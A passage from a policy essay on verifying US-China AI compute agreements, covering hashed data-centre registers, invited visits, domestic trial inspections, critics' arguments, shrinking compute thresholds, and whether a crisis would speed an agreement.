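Declarations are the first step at which governments irreversibly disclose facts about their own data centers. A first exchange could cover only civilian sites above 100 megawatts and give chip numbers in broad ranges. Daley's more demanding arrangement, with advance notice of every large training run, could follow. The declarations would have to leave out military sites at first. Researchers at CISS, Tsinghua University's center for security studies, expect mutual transparency about strategic capabilities to remain difficult in the near term.

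A government could also commit itself to a complete register without showing it to anyone. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten worked out a scheme of this kind for nuclear weapons. Applied to data centers, it would work like this:

1. The host writes an entry for each site, such as its location and number of chips, and adds a long random number.
2. It hands over only a hash of each entry. The random number matters because a rival could otherwise hash every plausible entry until one matched.
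3. When the host later invites a visit, it reveals the entry for that site along with its random number.
4. The visitors calculate the hash again and confirm that it matches the old one.

The host could not rewrite its register to suit the inspection. But it could have lied or left out a site at the start, so the scheme would not prove that the register was ever complete.

Invited visits would come next. Journalists have toured the Stargate site in Abilene, and a Chinese delegation on the same tour would learn very little. The offer would therefore carry little risk, but the visit would prove almost nothing about compliance. It would be useful as a rehearsal for the guards, lawyers and engineers. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites joint American and Soviet work on inspection techniques as a useful example.

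Trump has ruled out cross-border inspection for now. After the September summit with Xi, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Governments could hold trial inspections at home before admitting foreigners. Britain practiced challenge inspections on its own military sites in the late 1980s, and this helped shape the managed-access rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention. At a data center, the host could remove 50 of 5,000 declared chips or alter a few hours of logs, then see whether the inspectors notice. Later, American and Chinese teams could repeat the exercise at one site in each country. Because the host would have planted the errors, inspectors could report them without accusing anyone.

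A successful trial would not automatically lead to routine inspections, because those need an agreement with terms to check. Challenge inspections should come last because each one starts from a suspicion. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would move much faster, giving governments 120 days to hand over a full register of chips. That may be right in an emergency, but it would leave little time to practice.

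### Who gains from talking?

Some American critics think even the first steps would help China. Their best evidence is the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In an NPR interview carried in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the American delegation, said the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He added that Beijing might now welcome American hesitation about AI while it sells its own models around the world.

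But Center also sees changes since 2024. More Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, the leadership talks about them more openly, and several capable Chinese models have made the country more confident. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal for limits as a trap. If he is right, the early steps have a better chance than a treaty because they don't impose any limits.

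Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view of Chinese motives, arguing that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This is a serious reason to refuse limits that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to refuse talks about how to check them, because inspectors would have to make up for the difference between the two legal systems.

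The R Street Institute worries that harmless talks will drift toward enforceable limits. A sequence like this one is indeed meant to make limits possible, but governments can reduce the risk of drift by deciding on each step separately, with no promise to take the next. They also benefit from the talks themselves. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that a dialogue offers insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), though a Chinese official might read that as a reason to say less.

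Sheehan replies to critics that none of this requires trust. He sees the talks as a way to find out how well the other side understands the risks, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Officials who say they take a danger "very seriously" may be bluffing, but several hours of detailed questions often reveal whether they have thought about it. Such questions seem to reveal less about intentions, since a well-briefed delegation could discuss a risk expertly even if its government planned to ignore it. Sheehan accepts that understanding does not guarantee action.

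Sheehan also insists that the United States should not loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, and should walk away if looser controls are all Beijing wants. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) likewise recommends keeping the talks separate from economic competition. This is good advice for the first four steps, which directly benefit both countries, but it may not work for the fifth, the declaration of chips. China would give up more than the United States by declaring its chips, and would probably want something in return.

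### Is there time?

Thirty years passed between the Geneva talks of 1958 and the arrival of American inspectors at Votkinsk, and AI developers will not wait that long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies this estimate to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, with the same assumptions about chip speed as before.

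| When inspections start | Compute needed for the same ability | H100s needed to train it in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^25 FLOP | 11,600 |
| In 30 months | 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 740 |
| In five years | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 48 |

Outsiders could probably find the first of these sites, might miss the second and would almost certainly miss the third. The trend may not continue for five years, and by then governments might care only about much more powerful models. Even so, if the process is slow, the sites it was meant to limit could be too small to find by the time inspections begin.

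Some of these steps can overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that the first step takes 6 months, domestic inspections 12, expert exchanges 6, equipment tests 18, and declarations, visits and trials 6 each. Done one after another, they would take five years. But expert exchanges can begin while each government starts inspecting its own sites. One track would then consist of domestic inspections, declarations and visits, and the other of expert exchanges and equipment tests. Each track would take 24 months, and the trials that follow both would take another 6. Running the tracks at the same time would halve the total.

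This roughly matches Harack and colleagues' estimate of a few years, which assumes a serious effort that the two governments are not making now. A faster schedule would also mean taking the sensitive steps before either side had much evidence that the other kept its word.

### Waiting for an accident

Several people who follow the talks expect little progress until something goes badly wrong. In Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Jiang, who wrote half of the September proposals, predicts that each side may take steps of its own, but that joint ones "might also need some accident or crisis". Jeremie Harris described a possible accident to Shapira, in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. Harris wants the tools to enforce a deal to be ready by the time one happens.

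Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocks have often done more than long debate to bring new technologies under control. It cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helped lead to the 1963 test ban. The events of 2026 offer some support. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. This happened without any deaths, but the result so far is only a dialogue and a channel that did not work for months.

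Past crises also led to weaker agreements than the accident theory predicts. The treaty that followed the Cuban missile crisis banned only the nuclear tests that governments could detect without inspectors. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents. But forty years later, no worldwide treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to check how safely a reactor runs. Crises seem to speed up agreement on measures that governments are already able to carry out. If an AI disaster happened next year, the two governments could quickly agree to warn each other of accidents, but they would lack the tested equipment, trained inspectors and agreed definitions needed for inspection.

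An accident could even make access harder, because the country where it happened might fear blame and close the site, as Schaefer expects China would. So it would help to write the terms beforehand, with blanks for the numbers that only leaders can settle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, expects costly mistakes to continue until a catastrophe forces a rethink, and says governments "should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Much of the work needed now is the same whether inspection comes gradually or through a sudden deal.

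### Steps worth taking anyway

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks they prepare for turn out to be unlikely. The first four steps meet a similar standard. An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, even if inspections never follow. Each government would learn from domestic inspections what its own companies are doing and where thieves could get in. Expert exchanges cost little. Equipment that withstands attacks from both countries would also be useful to a bank that wants proof of what a cloud company did with the bank's data, or to export officials checking a data center in Malaysia.

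Trial inspections at home belong with these steps, because a government can hold them without telling its rival anything. Exchanged declarations are riskier because if the talks collapsed a month later, each side would still know where the other's chips were, and China would have lost more from the exchange. Hashed registers would reduce that loss, since a government could stop revealing entries at any time. Invited visits have modest value on their own, mainly as practice, and a single arrest for spying could set back all the earlier steps.
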